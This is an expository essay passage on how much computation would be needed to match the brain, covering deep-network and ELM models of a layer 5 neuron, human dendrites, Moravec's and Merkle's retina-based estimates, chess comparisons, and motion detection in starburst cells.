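Each of these models uses nearly every parameter once per millisecond, in one multiplication and one addition. Running a model therefore takes roughly 2,000 FLOP/s per parameter.

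| Model of the layer 5 cell | Parameters | AUC | FLOP/s per neuron | FLOP/s for 10¹¹ neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven-layer network | about 10 million | 0.991 | 2 × 10¹⁰ | 2 × 10²¹ |
| ELM | 53,000 | 0.991 | 10⁸ | 10¹⁹ |
| Smallest Branch-ELM | 5,329 | 0.9915 | 10⁷ | 10¹⁸ |
| Simple point neuron | 1,280 | 0.912 | 3 × 10⁶ | 3 × 10¹⁷ |

The smallest Branch-ELM can run with even less computation. Most of its parameters are synaptic weights, and it just adds up the weighted inputs on each branch. Because the effects of all spikes fade at the same rate, a program can keep one running total per branch and add to it only when a spike arrives. The rest of the network has 60 inputs (45 branch totals and 15 memory units), 30 hidden units and 15 outputs, so it needs 60 × 30 + 30 × 15 = 2,250 multiply-adds per millisecond. That is about 5 × 10⁶ FLOP/s per neuron, or 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s for the whole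 brain. The cortex's 16 billion neurons would need about 7 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, which is within Carlsmith's range.

The estimated computation for the same simulated cell has fallen by a factor of about 4,000, with no loss of accuracy in predicting spikes. The original figure mostly reflected a poor choice of network. The new figure is also only an upper bound, because someone may find a model that needs less computation.

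Defenders of dendritic computation are still right about the biology. The simple point neuron in the table is much worse at predicting spikes, and Spieler and colleagues found that ELM's accuracy dropped sharply when they removed its hidden layer. ELM also needed 10 to 20 memory units, far more than traditional neuron models have. The branch version works only if it is given information about which synapses are neighbours, and it does worse when the inputs are out of order. These results fit the idea that inputs interact within a branching tree, but capturing that interaction doesn't take billions of operations per second.

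Michael London himself told Quanta Magazine that the relation between a network's number of layers and its complexity is not obvious. The 1,000 artificial neurons do not mean that a real neuron is 1,000 times as complex as an artificial one. Carlsmith also points out that a thing can't necessarily do the work of the system needed to predict it. For example, a hurricane can't do the work of the supercomputer that forecasters need to predict it.

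### How much a branching tree can add

Dario Amodei suggested to Carlsmith a general reason to expect dendrites to take little compute to model. In many models, a stretch of dendrite adds up some of the neuron's inputs and applies a nonlinear operation to the sum. Because dendrites form a tree, the number of these operations cannot exceed the number of inputs.

Carlsmith gives an example with 1,000 inputs, counting 1 FLOP for each addition and 10 for each nonlinear operation. A point neuron, which sums its inputs and applies one nonlinear operation, needs 1,000 + 10 = 1,010 FLOP. If ten dendritic subunits each handle 100 inputs and the cell body combines their outputs, the total is 10 × (100 + 10) + 10 + 10 = 1,120 FLOP. Each subunit adds 11 FLOP, so a neuron with one subunit per input would need about 12 times as many FLOP as a point neuron.

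The argument has a gap, as Carlsmith recognises. It compares the tree with a point neuron that processes every input at every time step, whereas his own estimate counts additions only when spikes arrive. A neuron with 1,000 synapses, each receiving one spike a second, needs about one addition per millisecond. Updating a hundred subunits every millisecond, at 1 FLOP each, would take about a hundred times as much computation. In Branch-ELM, adding up the branches takes little computation, but the small network that processes the result runs every millisecond and accounts for nearly all of the remaining computation.

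Several of the experts Carlsmith consulted thought a few subunits would be enough to model a neuron. One recalled an estimate by Mel of about five per neuron. Markus Meister, who studies the retina, thought two point neurons could capture much of what a pyramidal cell does, which would only double an estimate based on point neurons. Carlsmith's survey includes some experimental support for this. In 2014 Naud and colleagues modelled a layer 5 pyramidal cell in a dish as two compartments and injected current at both ends. After allowing for the cell's own variability, the model achieved 72 per cent agreement with the real spike times. The best models had reached 76 per cent in the easier case where all the current goes into the cell body.

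Meister's factor of two is probably enough for many purposes, but matching the layer 5 simulation millisecond by millisecond took dozens of branches. An older result falls in between. In 2003 Poirazi, Brannon and Mel found that a two-layer network explained 94 per cent of the variation in the response of a detailed pyramidal cell model, against 82 per cent for a one-layer network. In *Bounds on the computational complexity of neurons due to dendritic morphology*, Agrawal and Buice (2025) also argue that a neuron is more than a threshold unit but less than a large deep network, because its dendritic tree has a limited number of nonlinear processes.

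### Human neurons

All these results concern rodent cells or models of them, and human pyramidal cells are bigger. The review *Enhanced information processing in the human neocortex* (2026) puts the average total length of the dendrites of a pyramidal cell in the upper layers of the cortex at 11.6 millimetres in humans and 5.5 in rodents. An estimate based on a rat neuron might therefore be too low.

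The Hebrew University group has compared the two species directly. *What makes human cortical pyramidal neurons functionally complex*, the preprint of the study, introduces a Functional Complexity Index based on how badly a standard network imitates a neuron. The researchers trained networks of the same design, with three layers of 128 channels, on simulations of 12 rat and 12 human pyramidal cells. Aizenbud, Yoeli and colleagues, in *FCI neuron TCNs*, the data behind the version published in 2026, define the index as:

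index = log₁₀(1000 × (1 − AUC)) / 2

An AUC of 0.999 gives an index of 0, and an AUC of 0.9 gives 1. The rat cells scored between 0.19 and 0.25 and the human cells between 0.31 and 0.43. The researchers attribute the difference mainly to the larger membrane area and the branching pattern of human dendrites, and to denser and more strongly nonlinear NMDA receptors.

The index measures how much error remains when the network's design stays the same, not how much computing a cell requires. For the highest-scoring human cell, 1 − AUC was about 0.007, against 0.002 for the lowest-scoring rat cell. Even the human cell that was hardest to imitate had an AUC above 0.992, so a three-layer network imitated all 24 cells to roughly the standard that the 2021 study had set for one rat cell. This comparison is loose, because these simulations used simpler dendrites and a different test set. The study doesn't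 show how much larger a model would have to be to imitate a human cell as accurately as a rat cell.

These data also confirm that the number of layers is a poor guide to how much computation a network needs. Each stored network takes up 59 megabytes, at four bytes per number, so it has about 15 million parameters. That makes it larger than the seven-layer network whose computation Carlsmith estimated, though it has fewer than half as many layers. An ELM fit to a human cell would be more informative, but nobody seems to have published one.

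Dendrites may also make human brains more capable by shaping how neurons connect, which has little to do with computation inside a cell. *Of mice and men* found that human pyramidal cells have especially dense dendrites near the cell body. In its reconstructions of cortical tissue, this shape gave human cells more complex patterns of connection than mouse cells, even though the human cells were much further apart. A synapse count already reflects some of this added complexity.

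### What a single neuron can learn to do

Beniaguev and his colleagues had proposed a more direct test, which was to train a layer 5 neuron on a useful task such as recognising handwritten digits. Carlsmith wrote that if biological neurons could perform tasks thought to require very large networks, this would be very strong evidence of hidden capacity. Paul Christiano told Carlsmith he was very sceptical that a single cortical neuron could classify digits.

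*What can a neuron compute* (2026) reports a version of this test. The researchers trained a detailed model of a rat layer 5 cell by adjusting the strengths and positions of its synapses, using a deep network that imitates the cell to work out the adjustments. After training, the simulated cell classified natural images and sounds much better than a simple point neuron. It also learned 10-bit parity, which means telling whether the number of ones among ten binary digits is odd or even. Performance fell markedly when the researchers removed the NMDA receptors or collapsed the branches.

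This is the best evidence so far that one pyramidal cell could do the work of several simple units. But it is again a simulation, and the training method used information that a living cell might not have. The tasks also don't support an estimate of 10¹⁰ FLOP/s per neuron. No single threshold unit can compute parity, but a program can do it for ten binary digits with nine elementary operations. Parity therefore doesn't meet Carlsmith's condition that the tasks should need very large networks.

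Even if a neuron can do all this in principle, the brain may use its dendrites for a simpler task. *Dendritic nonlinearities are tuned for efficient spike-based computations in cortical circuits* argues that neurons in a circuit often need to compute with smoothly varying quantities but receive only spikes, and that nonlinear dendrites help them recover those quantities efficiently. The theory correctly predicted how two types of pyramidal cell respond to patterned stimulation. A program that passes ordinary numbers between its units would not have this problem, so it might not need an equivalent of nonlinear dendrites.

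Researchers also haven't settled whether complex neurons have any advantage over a larger number of simple ones. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador called this an open question when the 2021 study appeared. Researchers can now examine it in artificial networks. *The Computational Value of Sensory-Aligned Receptive Fields Depends on Neuronal Expressivity* (2026) builds networks of ELM neurons and varies the number of memory units in each neuron separately from the number of neurons.

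Dendrites may matter more for learning than for processing. *Dendritic structure enables powerful plasticity* (Wilmes, Pfister and colleagues, 2026) reviews models in which separate compartments let a synapse calculate how far the cell's activity is from what it should be, and change its strength accordingly. Networks of such cells can learn much harder tasks than the Hebbian rules in Carlsmith's lower estimates allow. The networks trained to imitate a layer 5 cell leave this learning out, because the simulated cell's synapses had fixed strengths. If the models are right, the extra computation should be counted in the estimate for learning.

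## Moravec's estimate from the retina

Hans Moravec worked out how much computing a robot would need to do the retina's job, then multiplied that by how many times larger the brain is than the retina. This method doesn't require a model of the neuron.

In the early 1970s Moravec was writing programs that judged distance by comparing camera images from different viewpoints. His laboratory's computer, which ran at about 1 MIPS, was far too slow to do this in real time. His adviser, the AI pioneer John McCarthy, believed that existing computers were fast enough for human-level intelligence and that only the theory was missing. Moravec disagreed and tried to estimate the shortfall. He compared switching operations in the brain with those in computer circuits and arrived at 10¹² operations per second. Moravec (2004) recalls in *Robot Predictions Evolution* that people at the time found this horribly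 pessimistic. In the mid-1980s he made a new estimate, based on the retina, for his book *Mind Children* (1988).

### The calculation

Moravec needed a piece of nervous tissue whose work computers could already do. He chose the retina because its output cells do something similar to robot programs that find edges and movement in video images. Anders Sandberg questioned this choice in the *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998). Moravec agreed that the retina is atypical, and said he would use another structure if he had convincing computational equivalents for one.

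Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, gives the best-known version of the calculation:

1. Each of the optic nerve's million fibres carries a signal about one patch of the image, indicating how the light there differs over space or time. Moravec counts this as a million edge or motion detections per image.
2. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions to make one such detection from a comparable video image, so a whole image takes 100 million instructions.
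3. The retina seems to process about ten images per second. Keeping up with it takes a billion instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS.
4. A brain of 1,500 cubic centimetres is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching it would take 10¹⁴ instructions per second, or 100 million MIPS.

A detection could take about 100 instructions. To compare the centre of a patch with its surroundings, a program might fetch each of the 49 points in a seven-by-seven square from memory, then add it to a running total or subtract it. At two instructions per point, that makes 98.

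In the formula for the functional method, the whole calculation is:

retina × *s* × *k* = 10⁹ × 100,000 × 1 = 10¹⁴ instructions per second

In his article, Moravec leaves out the density ratio, *k*, and so assumes that a cubic centimetre of brain needs as much computing as a cubic centimetre of retina.

### How the figure changed

*Mind Children* gave the same figure for the retina but a lower one, 10¹³, for the brain. *The Universal Robot* (Moravec, 1991) equated a retina to one Cray 2, a supercomputer of the time, and a brain to ten thousand. According to his 2004 account, Moravec had scaled up from the retina to the brain by number of neurons. For his 1998 book *Robot*, he scaled by volume instead because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina. This raised his estimate for the brain tenfold.

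The 1988 figure can't come from a simple neuron count, though, because the brain's hundred billion neurons are 1,000 times the retina's 100 million, not 10,000 times. Moravec may already have been allowing for neuron size, since Carlsmith quotes a remark from *Mind Children* that the retina's neurons are smaller and more tightly packed than average.

Later versions of the estimate compared weights. In *Rise of the Robots*, a 1999 magazine article, Moravec counts only the retina's 0.02 grams of image-processing circuitry and leaves out the light-sensing cells that make up most of its tissue. A 1,500-gram brain is 75,000 times heavier than this circuitry, which again gives about 100 million MIPS.

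Moravec (2000), in *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*, raised the number of instructions per detection from 100 to "a few hundred" but still arrived at almost 100 million MIPS for the brain. At 300 instructions per detection, the retina would need 3,000 MIPS and the brain 225 million MIPS, so Moravec evidently did not consider a factor of two or three important. He called the step from retina to brain "a risky extrapolation that must serve until something better emerges".

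### Merkle's version

The computer scientist Ralph Merkle published a similar calculation a year after *Mind Children*. Merkle (1989), in *Energy Limits to the Computational Power of the Human Brain*, assumed that a ganglion cell's centre-surround computation takes about 100 additions and happens about 100 times per second. He credits these figures to a private communication from Tom Binford. For the whole retina, they give:

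100 additions × 100 per second × 10⁶ fibres = 10¹⁰ additions per second

Merkle then scaled up by the number of neurons. He took 10⁸ for the retina and between 10¹⁰ and 10¹² for the brain, which is 100 to 10,000 times as many, so he estimated that the brain could do 10¹² to 10¹⁴ operations per second.

| Estimate | Retina (operations per second) | *s* | Basis for *s* | Brain (operations per second) |
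|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1988 | 10⁹ | 10,000 | Neurons | 10¹³ |
| Merkle, 1989 | 10¹⁰ | 100 to 10,000 | Neurons | 10¹² to 10¹⁴ |
| Moravec, 1998 | 10⁹ | 100,000 | Volume | 10¹⁴ |
| Moravec, 1999 | at least 10⁹ | 75,000 | Weight | about 10¹⁴ |

Merkle gives a range only because he was uncertain how many neurons the brain has. With the modern figure of 86 billion, his method gives about 10¹³.

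Merkle said his result agreed well with Moravec's, but the agreement is partly luck, because two differences cancel. Merkle's figure for the retina is ten times Moravec's, while the true ratio of brain neurons to retinal neurons is about a tenth of the factor Moravec used in 1988. If Merkle had scaled by volume, as Moravec did later, his result would have been 10¹⁵.

Merkle's and Moravec's figures for the retina differ because Merkle assumes it repeats its computation 100 times per second, while Moravec assumes only ten. According to Carlsmith, Moravec chose ten because people cannot tell separate images apart when they arrive faster than about ten per second. But Moravec also acknowledged that people can see a light flicker at up to about 50 flashes per second. To register each flash and the dark gap after it, a program would have to process 100 images per second, which is Merkle's rate.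 An artificial retina that had to pass on everything a person can see would therefore need closer to 10¹⁰ operations per second, even if it only detected edges and motion.

Merkle compared his result with two of his other estimates, the synapse count that gave 10¹⁶ operations per second and a limit based on energy. He calculated that a nerve impulse uses about 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ joules to travel one millimetre, so the 10 watts he thought available for useful work could move impulses at most 2 × 10¹⁵ millimetres per second in total. He estimated that a signal passes about one synapse per millimetre, which makes the limit 2 × 10¹⁵ synapse operations per second.

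These results are about 100 to 1,000 times higher than the middle of his range from the retina. Merkle was not surprised, because he thought an addition was a more powerful operation than one impulse passing through a synapse. But for the retina itself, the two methods give similar results. According to Carlsmith, the engineer Sarpeshkar assumed one multiplication for each of the retina's roughly one billion synapses, 12 times per second, and also got about 10¹⁰. The estimates differ when scaled up to the whole brain because, by Merkle's numbers, the brain has a million times as many synapses as the retina but only about a thousand times as many neurons.

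### What the estimate assumes

Moravec's figure of 100 million MIPS is enough only if edge and motion detection fairly describes the retina's job and takes about as much computing as he says. The brain must also be about 100,000 times the size of the retina, and its tissue must need about as much computing per cubic centimetre as the retina's.

The best-supported of these figures is the amount of computing needed for a detection, because it comes from programs that worked. Moravec had worked in the field for decades, and he listed what programs could do with different amounts of computing. With 1 MIPS a program could follow a white line, with 100 MIPS it could follow a road, and he thought 1,000 MIPS would be enough for a coarse three-dimensional sense of the surroundings. He took the speeds of recent computers from standard benchmarks, which he said usually agreed to within a factor of two.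 Barak Pearlmutter, one of the experts Carlsmith consulted, expected Moravec's figures for robot vision to be accurate.

The description of the retina's function is less reliable, since ganglion cells signal more than edges and motion. Moravec's figure for the brain's size relative to the retina also depends on the measure used, and it changed when he switched from neuron count to volume.

Moravec had the least evidence for the value of *k*. In his essay *Ripples and Puddles* (2000), he writes that most of the brain is still mysterious but that all its neurons seem to work about as hard as those in the visual system. He doesn't say how this could be checked. In the 1998 exchange he gave reasons why the retina might be either more or less computationally dense than other tissue, so he did not regard *k* = 1 as established.

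The formula multiplies these quantities, so an error in any of them changes the result by the same factor. If the program needs one more instruction per detection, the estimate for the brain rises by 10¹² instructions per second. If the retina's full job takes ten times as much computing as Moravec thought, and the rest of the brain needs ten times as much per cubic centimetre as the retina, the estimate is a hundred times too low. Errors in opposite directions can cancel, so the estimate could be about right even if several assumptions are wrong.

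If all four assumptions hold, a computer running at 100 million MIPS could match the brain with suitable programs, but a smaller computer might also be enough. Even a program that detects edges can sometimes save work by reusing sums from overlapping patches. Moravec often wrote as if he had found the minimum. In the caption to *Power rating of natural and artificial thinkers* (1998), a chart from his book, he says he rates people, animals and machines by the smallest universal computer needed to mimic their behaviour. His experience with efficient vision programs is some evidence about the minimum for edge detection, but he gives no argument against the possibility of a program that needs much less computation. He also notes that a universal computer may need ten or more times the resources of a machine built for a single task.

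The estimate from the retina also covers only speed, not the knowledge the programs would need. Hanson pointed out that many AI researchers thought their programs lacked knowledge, not speed, and asked why Moravec believed otherwise. Moravec answered that most intuitive thinking is unconscious and needs both trillions of operations per second and trillions of bytes of accumulated knowledge.

### A thousand instructions per neuron

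Dividing 10¹⁴ instructions per second among 100 billion neurons gives each neuron 1,000. Moravec saw that this is probably too few to simulate a neuron, which can fire up to 1,000 precisely timed spikes per second. That rate is also less than a tenth of the 13,000 FLOP/s that Izhikevich's simple spiking model needs.

Moravec replied that his figure is for very efficient programs that reproduce what a group of about a thousand neurons does as a whole, without simulating the neurons themselves. Each group would get a million instructions per second, which the program could use in any way that gave the right output. He added that almost all nervous systems contain groups that large.

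But Moravec's figure per neuron is much lower for the retina, the one place where he had such programs. The retina has about 100 neurons for each fibre of the optic nerve, and his program uses 1,000 instructions per second for each fibre's signal. That is ten instructions per second per neuron, a hundredth of what he assumes for the average neuron in the brain.

The difference comes from scaling by volume. The brain has 100,000 times the retina's volume but only about 1,000 times its neurons, so setting *k* to 1 for each cubic centimetre is the same as setting it to 100 for each neuron. If every neuron in the brain needed only as much computing as one in the retina, the total would be 10¹², not the 10¹⁴ that Moravec repeats in *Ripples and Puddles*. His larger figure holds only if the brain's bigger neurons do correspondingly more computing.

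In the same essay, Moravec writes that a program that replaces whole groups of neurons needs less computing than one that represents every neuron, perhaps a lot less, but someone first has to discover an efficient way of doing what each group does. Programs that replaced even larger pieces might run on existing computers, he says, but could be extremely hard to devise.

Engineers had already discovered how to detect edges efficiently. Nobody has done the same for most of the brain, so Moravec's estimate also assumes that equally efficient programs exist for circuits whose function is unknown. Copying those circuits neuron by neuron would require a faster computer than he estimated.

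### Checking the result against memory and chess

Moravec checked his estimate against the brain's memory capacity. If each of 10¹⁴ synapses stores about one byte, the brain holds 100 million megabytes. Computers have typically had about one megabyte of memory for each MIPS of speed, and at that ratio the brain would have 100 million MIPS, the same figure he had estimated.

This is weak support because, by Moravec's own account, the ratio reflects what people want from computers, since a machine with one megabyte per MIPS can run through its whole memory in about a second. He mentions audio and video processors with many MIPS per megabyte, and data archives with many megabytes per MIPS. A brain need not have the same ratio as a desktop computer. With 10¹⁵ synapses, the upper end of Carlsmith's range, the same reasoning would give a billion MIPS.

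His other check was chess. In 1997 the IBM machine Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a match. Its specialised chips examined 200 million positions per second. Chess programs on ordinary computers used about 16,000 instructions for each position, so an ordinary computer would have needed the following speed to keep up:

200 million × 16,000 = 3.2 × 10¹² instructions per second, or about 3 million MIPS

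That is about a thirtieth of 100 million MIPS. Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply his brainpower to chess with one-thirtieth efficiency, though Moravec (1998), in *Power and Presence*, adds that hardly anyone else could. If so, Kasparov and the machine had about the same computing power available for chess, which would explain why they played about equally well.

However, Moravec had no independent measurement of Kasparov's efficiency. He obtained the fraction by dividing Deep Blue's speed by his own estimate for the brain, then judged it plausible. The fraction would have been about a third with the 1988 estimate of 10¹³, and about one in 30,000 with the top of Carlsmith's range, 10¹⁷. Either is hard to rule out, because human brains did not evolve to play chess. Moravec rates people's ability to carry out general-purpose calculations at less than a millionth of a MIPS,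 less than one part in 10¹⁴ of his figure for the whole brain.

Deep Blue's speed is also a poor guide to how much computing good chess requires. *Measuring hardware overhang* (2020), a post on the forum LessWrong, tested the modern chess program Stockfish with much less computing power than usual. It estimated that Stockfish would match Deep Blue on a 100-megahertz 486 personal computer from 1994. Such a processor completes at most one instruction per clock cycle, so it runs at no more than 100 MIPS, about a thirty-thousandth of Moravec's figure for Deep Blue. However, the test used a gigabyte of memory, which almost no personal computer had in 1994. A follow-up, *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, gave a more cautious estimate of two to three orders of magnitude for the overall gap, or about ten years of hardware progress.

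If 100 MIPS is enough to play like Kasparov, Moravec's reasoning implies that Kasparov used his brain for chess with an efficiency of one in a million. Alternatively, the brain may have far less computing power than Moravec thought. We can't tell from chess which is right. The efficiency Moravec found plausible, one in thirty, depended on the chess software of 1997.

The match is also weaker evidence than it appeared that Deep Blue and Kasparov were equally strong. Deep Blue won, but AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* points out that this doesn't make it the stronger player overall. The best computer rating passed the best human rating only in 2006, when the program Rybka reached 2902, compared with Kasparov's 2851. Correcting for this makes a small difference compared with the uncertainty about how much of the brain a chess player uses.

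A chess program can show how much computing power is enough to play chess. Estimating the whole brain's computing power from that figure also requires knowing what share of the brain's capacity goes into chess and how well the brain uses that share, and Moravec had to guess both.

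## Whether a neuron's complexity matters once the tissue's function is reproduced

If 1,000 MIPS is enough to do the retina's job, the complexity of the cells it replaces seems irrelevant to estimates like Moravec's, which are based on the tissue's function. A common objection to these estimates is that neurons are far more complex than they allow. That objection does apply to estimates that count neurons and synapses, which rise when each cell is modeled in more detail.

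In full, the argument is:

1. A program running at 1,000 MIPS can turn the light that reaches the eye into the signals that the retina sends down the optic nerve.
2. The retina affects the rest of the brain only through those signals.
3. So 1,000 MIPS is enough to replace the retina, whatever goes on inside its neurons.
4. The rest of the brain needs about as much computing per cubic centimetre as the retina, and is 100,000 times as large.
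5. So 100 million MIPS is enough to replace the brain, whatever goes on inside its neurons.

The retina's neurons may process a lot of information in their dendrites. But if the program does the retina's whole job, it produces the same result without those neurons, so its 1,000 MIPS already covers that processing.

The conclusion about the whole brain is less secure because it also depends on the density ratio, *k*. Suppose biologists discovered that every neuron, in the retina and elsewhere, does ten times as much internal processing as they thought. A mechanistic estimate that included this processing would rise tenfold. Moravec's would stay the same, because the same program would still do the retina's job and the ratio between the retina and the rest of the brain would not change. But if the discovery applied only to neurons outside the retina, and the extra processing contributed to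 the brain's function, *k* could rise as much as tenfold, and so could the estimate for the brain.

A critic of Moravec therefore has to show not only that neurons are complex, but also that their complexity does useful work that a program would need a lot of computing to reproduce, and that the rest of the brain does more of this work per cubic centimetre than the retina does.

Two retina specialists doubt that retinal neurons are unusually simple. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Markus Meister* (2019), Meister says the retina probably has a hundred cell types, intricate small circuits and almost every known neurotransmitter. E.J. Chichilnisky, who is developing an artificial retina at Stanford, sees no reason to expect a large difference in complexity between types of neuron, according to Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor E.J. Chichilnisky* (2020).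 Neither has measured how much this complexity contributes to the tissue's function.

### Motion detection in starburst cells

The retina contains a clear case of dendritic computation. The dendrites of a starburst amacrine cell spread out from the cell body in all directions. Each dendrite receives signals along its whole length and sends signals from near its tip. It responds more strongly to something moving outwards, from the cell body to the tip, than to something moving inwards.

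Some ganglion cells respond best to motion in one direction, and depend on starburst cells to do so. *Two mechanisms for direction selectivity* reports that when researchers destroyed the starburst cells of mice and rabbits, ganglion cells that normally receive inhibitory signals from those cells lost this preference. The animals also lost the reflex that makes the eyes follow a moving scene. *Origins of direction selectivity in the primate retina* describes direction-selective starburst cells in macaques too.

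Hausselt, Euler and colleagues (2007), in *A Dendrite-Autonomous Mechanism for Direction Selectivity in Retinal Starburst Amacrine Cells*, tested whether the dendrites can detect the direction of motion by themselves. An electrode can record only from the cell body, where the dendrites' signals tend to cancel when a bar sweeps across the whole cell, because it moves outwards along some dendrites and inwards along others. So the researchers used circular waves of light that expanded from the cell body or contracted towards it, which made all the dendrites respond alike.

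In 90 per cent of the 83 cells, expanding waves produced the larger response at the wave's own frequency. The responses also contained multiples of that frequency, which a linear system cannot generate. When the researchers used drugs to block inhibition from other cells, the starburst cells still responded more strongly to expanding waves. Hausselt and colleagues concluded that the dendrites can compute direction themselves, using voltage-gated channels and a difference in voltage between the tips and the cell body. Earlier models without such channels had predicted only small differences between the two directions, with a weaker response to outward motion at the cell body, whereas experiments found a stronger one.

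The details remained in dispute. Oesch and Taylor (2010) still called the mechanism uncertain in *Tetrodotoxin-Resistant Sodium Channels Contribute to Directional Responses in Starburst Amacrine Cells*. *Analogous Convergence of Sustained and Transient Inputs* describes a wiring-based proposal in which bipolar cells with long-lasting responses connect near the cell body and those with brief responses connect further out. Mouse recordings in *Dendritic mGluR2 and perisomatic Kv3 signaling regulate dendritic computation* suggest that each dendrite combines its own inputs with a signal gathered from the whole cell, while mGluR2 receptors and Kv3 potassium channels help keep the dendrites separate.

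A program can detect the direction of motion without any of this. Haag, Mishra and Borst (2017), in *A common directional tuning mechanism of Drosophila motion-sensing neurons*, explain that the two main models of motion detection both delay the signal from one point in the image and compare it with the signal from a neighbouring point. For points A and B, a simple version is:

output = A(before) × B(now) − B(before) × A(now)

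Let 1 stand for light and 0 for dark. If a spot jumps from A to B, the output is 1 × 1 − 0 × 0 = 1. If it jumps from B to A, the output is −1. Steady light on both points gives 1 − 1 = 0.

This takes two multiplications and a subtraction. *Asymmetric ON-OFF processing of visual motion cancels variability* uses the same arithmetic in a model of fly vision, but replaces "before" and "now" with filters that blend the light from the last few dozen milliseconds. Updating the filters brings the total to roughly 20 operations per step, well within the 100 instructions that Moravec allowed for each detection. At 100 steps per second, a detector needs about 2,000 FLOP/s.

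Simulating a starburst cell would take far more computation than reproducing its function. If a model divided the cell into 100 compartments, and each needed the 1.2 million FLOP/s that Izhikevich counted for a Hodgkin-Huxley neuron, the model would need 120 million FLOP/s. Even if the cell did the work of 50 motion detectors, a program could do that work with 100,000 FLOP/s.

The simple detector only approximates the retina's direction-selective ganglion cells. Its output quadruples if the contrast doubles at both points, while those cells distinguish directions reliably over a wide range of contrasts and speeds. Real cells may also combine several methods. Haag and colleagues found that the motion-sensing cells they studied in fruit flies both strengthen the response to motion in the preferred direction and suppress the response to motion in the opposite direction. With one division added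 for the suppression and another to adjust for contrast, the detector would still need only a few dozen operations.

Many different circuits can detect the direction of motion. Poleg-Polsky (2026), in *Machine learning discovers numerous new computational principles supporting elementary motion detection*, used machine learning to search for simulated circuits that respond more to motion in one direction. He found eight basic methods, four of them new. A simulated ganglion cell scored 23.8 per cent on an index of direction selectivity when its inputs differed only in timing, as in the classical delay model, 22.1 per cent when they differed only in the size of their receptive fields, and 2.4 per cent when they were identical.

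These results support the idea that one can estimate the computing needed for a function without knowing which mechanism the tissue uses. But the circuits that relied on receptive-field size detected motion considerably earlier than those that relied on timing. If an animal needs the faster signal to escape a predator, a program has to detect motion as quickly as the tissue does, as well as identify its direction.

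### Rhythms in a crab and multiplication in a locust

About 30 neurons in the stomach of crabs and their relatives produce rhythms that control muscle movements. Eve Marder and colleagues reproduced these rhythms using Hodgkin-Huxley models that treat each cell as a single compartment. In a 2004 study that Carlsmith cites, Prinz and colleagues simulated more than 20 million versions of a three-cell model of part of the circuit, varying the synapse strengths and cell properties. Very different combinations produced similar rhythms. Chichilnisky adds that the real network can behave the same way with different ion channels and gene activity.

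A program that only had to produce the rhythm would not need to copy any particular set of channels. Carlsmith suspects it would not need model neurons at all, since a few lines of code can switch units on and off in a fixed order.

However, Marder told Carlsmith that the biological details help the circuit change smoothly from one mode of operation to another, which most computational models cannot do. A program that reproduces one rhythm perfectly therefore doesn't reproduce everything the circuit does. Part of this flexibility comes from chemicals that alter the network's activity, dozens of which act on the crab's stomach circuit. Cells have to make each chemical, release it, and detect it with a receptor that distinguishes it from the others. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Stephen Baccus* (2020), Baccus, a Stanford neurobiologist who models the retina, suggests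 that a program could represent 20 such chemicals with a list of 20 numbers. The program would still have to calculate how each chemical affects the circuit, but it could leave out the chemistry of making, releasing and detecting it.

The locust's collision-avoidance circuit is a simpler case. When something approaches on a collision course, its image grows, and the locust jumps out of the way. Researchers think the dendrites and cell body of one neuron in this circuit take logarithms, add and multiply. If they are right, a program can use a few lines of arithmetic instead of simulating much of the neuron's biophysics.

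### Counting transistors

Carlsmith also applied the mechanistic method to a computer chip. The V100, a graphics processor used for AI, has about 2 × 10¹⁰ transistors and a clock that ticks about 10⁹ times per second. Someone who didn't know how it worked might allow one FLOP per transistor per tick:

2 × 10¹⁰ × 10⁹ = 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s

The chip performs about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, so this estimate is 200,000 times too high. It counts a whole calculation for every transistor on every clock tick, but a transistor is only a switch, and multiplying two numbers takes many switches.

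The 6502 microprocessor shows how inefficient it can be to simulate a system part by part. The original chip ran at about 1 megahertz. Enthusiasts simulated its transistors on a computer running at about 1 gigahertz, a thousand times faster, but the simulated chip ran at only 1 kilohertz, a thousand times slower than the original. Carlsmith takes this to suggest a roughly millionfold overhead, though he notes other simulations may be more efficient.

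These ratios can't be used to correct an estimate for the brain, because nobody knows whether a neuron corresponds to a transistor, a group of transistors or a small processor. Carlsmith also warns that an estimate may instead be too low if the chosen model leaves out something essential. Such a model won't perform the task however much computing it gets.

### A thousand neurons and ten variables

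There is some direct evidence that counting neurons overstates how much a program has to calculate. If 1,000 neurons acted independently, describing their activity at any moment would take 1,000 numbers. But Carlsmith cites a 2017 paper by Wärnberg and Kumar, who report that around ten variables account for the activity of local networks of thousands of neurons. The neurons' activity rises and falls in a limited number of patterns, so a few numbers describe most of it.

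Meister suggests that one reason is that neurons are noisy, so the brain probably uses huge numbers of them to represent a variable that a single neuron could not represent reliably. A digital computer doesn't have this problem and can store the variable once.

Modelling groups of neurons rather than individual ones could take much less computation. Suppose a program describes a group of 1,000 neurons with ten variables and calculates each variable's next value as a weighted sum of all ten. One update takes about 200 operations, so 100 updates per second take 20,000 FLOP/s for the group. That is 20 FLOP/s per neuron, compared with 13,000 FLOP/s per neuron for Izhikevich's spiking model. Carlsmith did not pursue this possibility but writes that it would be his first choice for further research.

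The number of variables does not determine how much computing is needed to update them, though. Carlsmith gives the example of RSA-240, a number only about 800 bits long, whose two prime factors took the equivalent of about 900 years on one processor core to find. Meister knows of no evidence that people's ordinary tasks require so much computing on so little information. He estimates that typing, speech, piano playing and other human movements carry only 10 to 40 bits per second.

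The experiments may also understate the number of variables. The tasks that neuroscientists can give laboratory animals are mostly very simple, and a circuit may use more variables when the animal does something harder.

### When nobody knows the function

Engineers designed the V100 and the 6502, so they knew what the chips were for. Biologists discovered direction-selective ganglion cells in the 1960s by showing moving patterns to the retina and recording its output, decades before they could examine how a starburst dendrite works. In both cases, people could write a short program because they already knew what the program had to do.

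Nobody can do this for most of the cortex. Meister says that in the middle of the brain it is unclear which features of a series of spikes matter and which are accidents of how the tissue works. He also doubts that researchers will manage to assign each region a clear job, because the regions are so interconnected that a signal injected into one turns up in many others.

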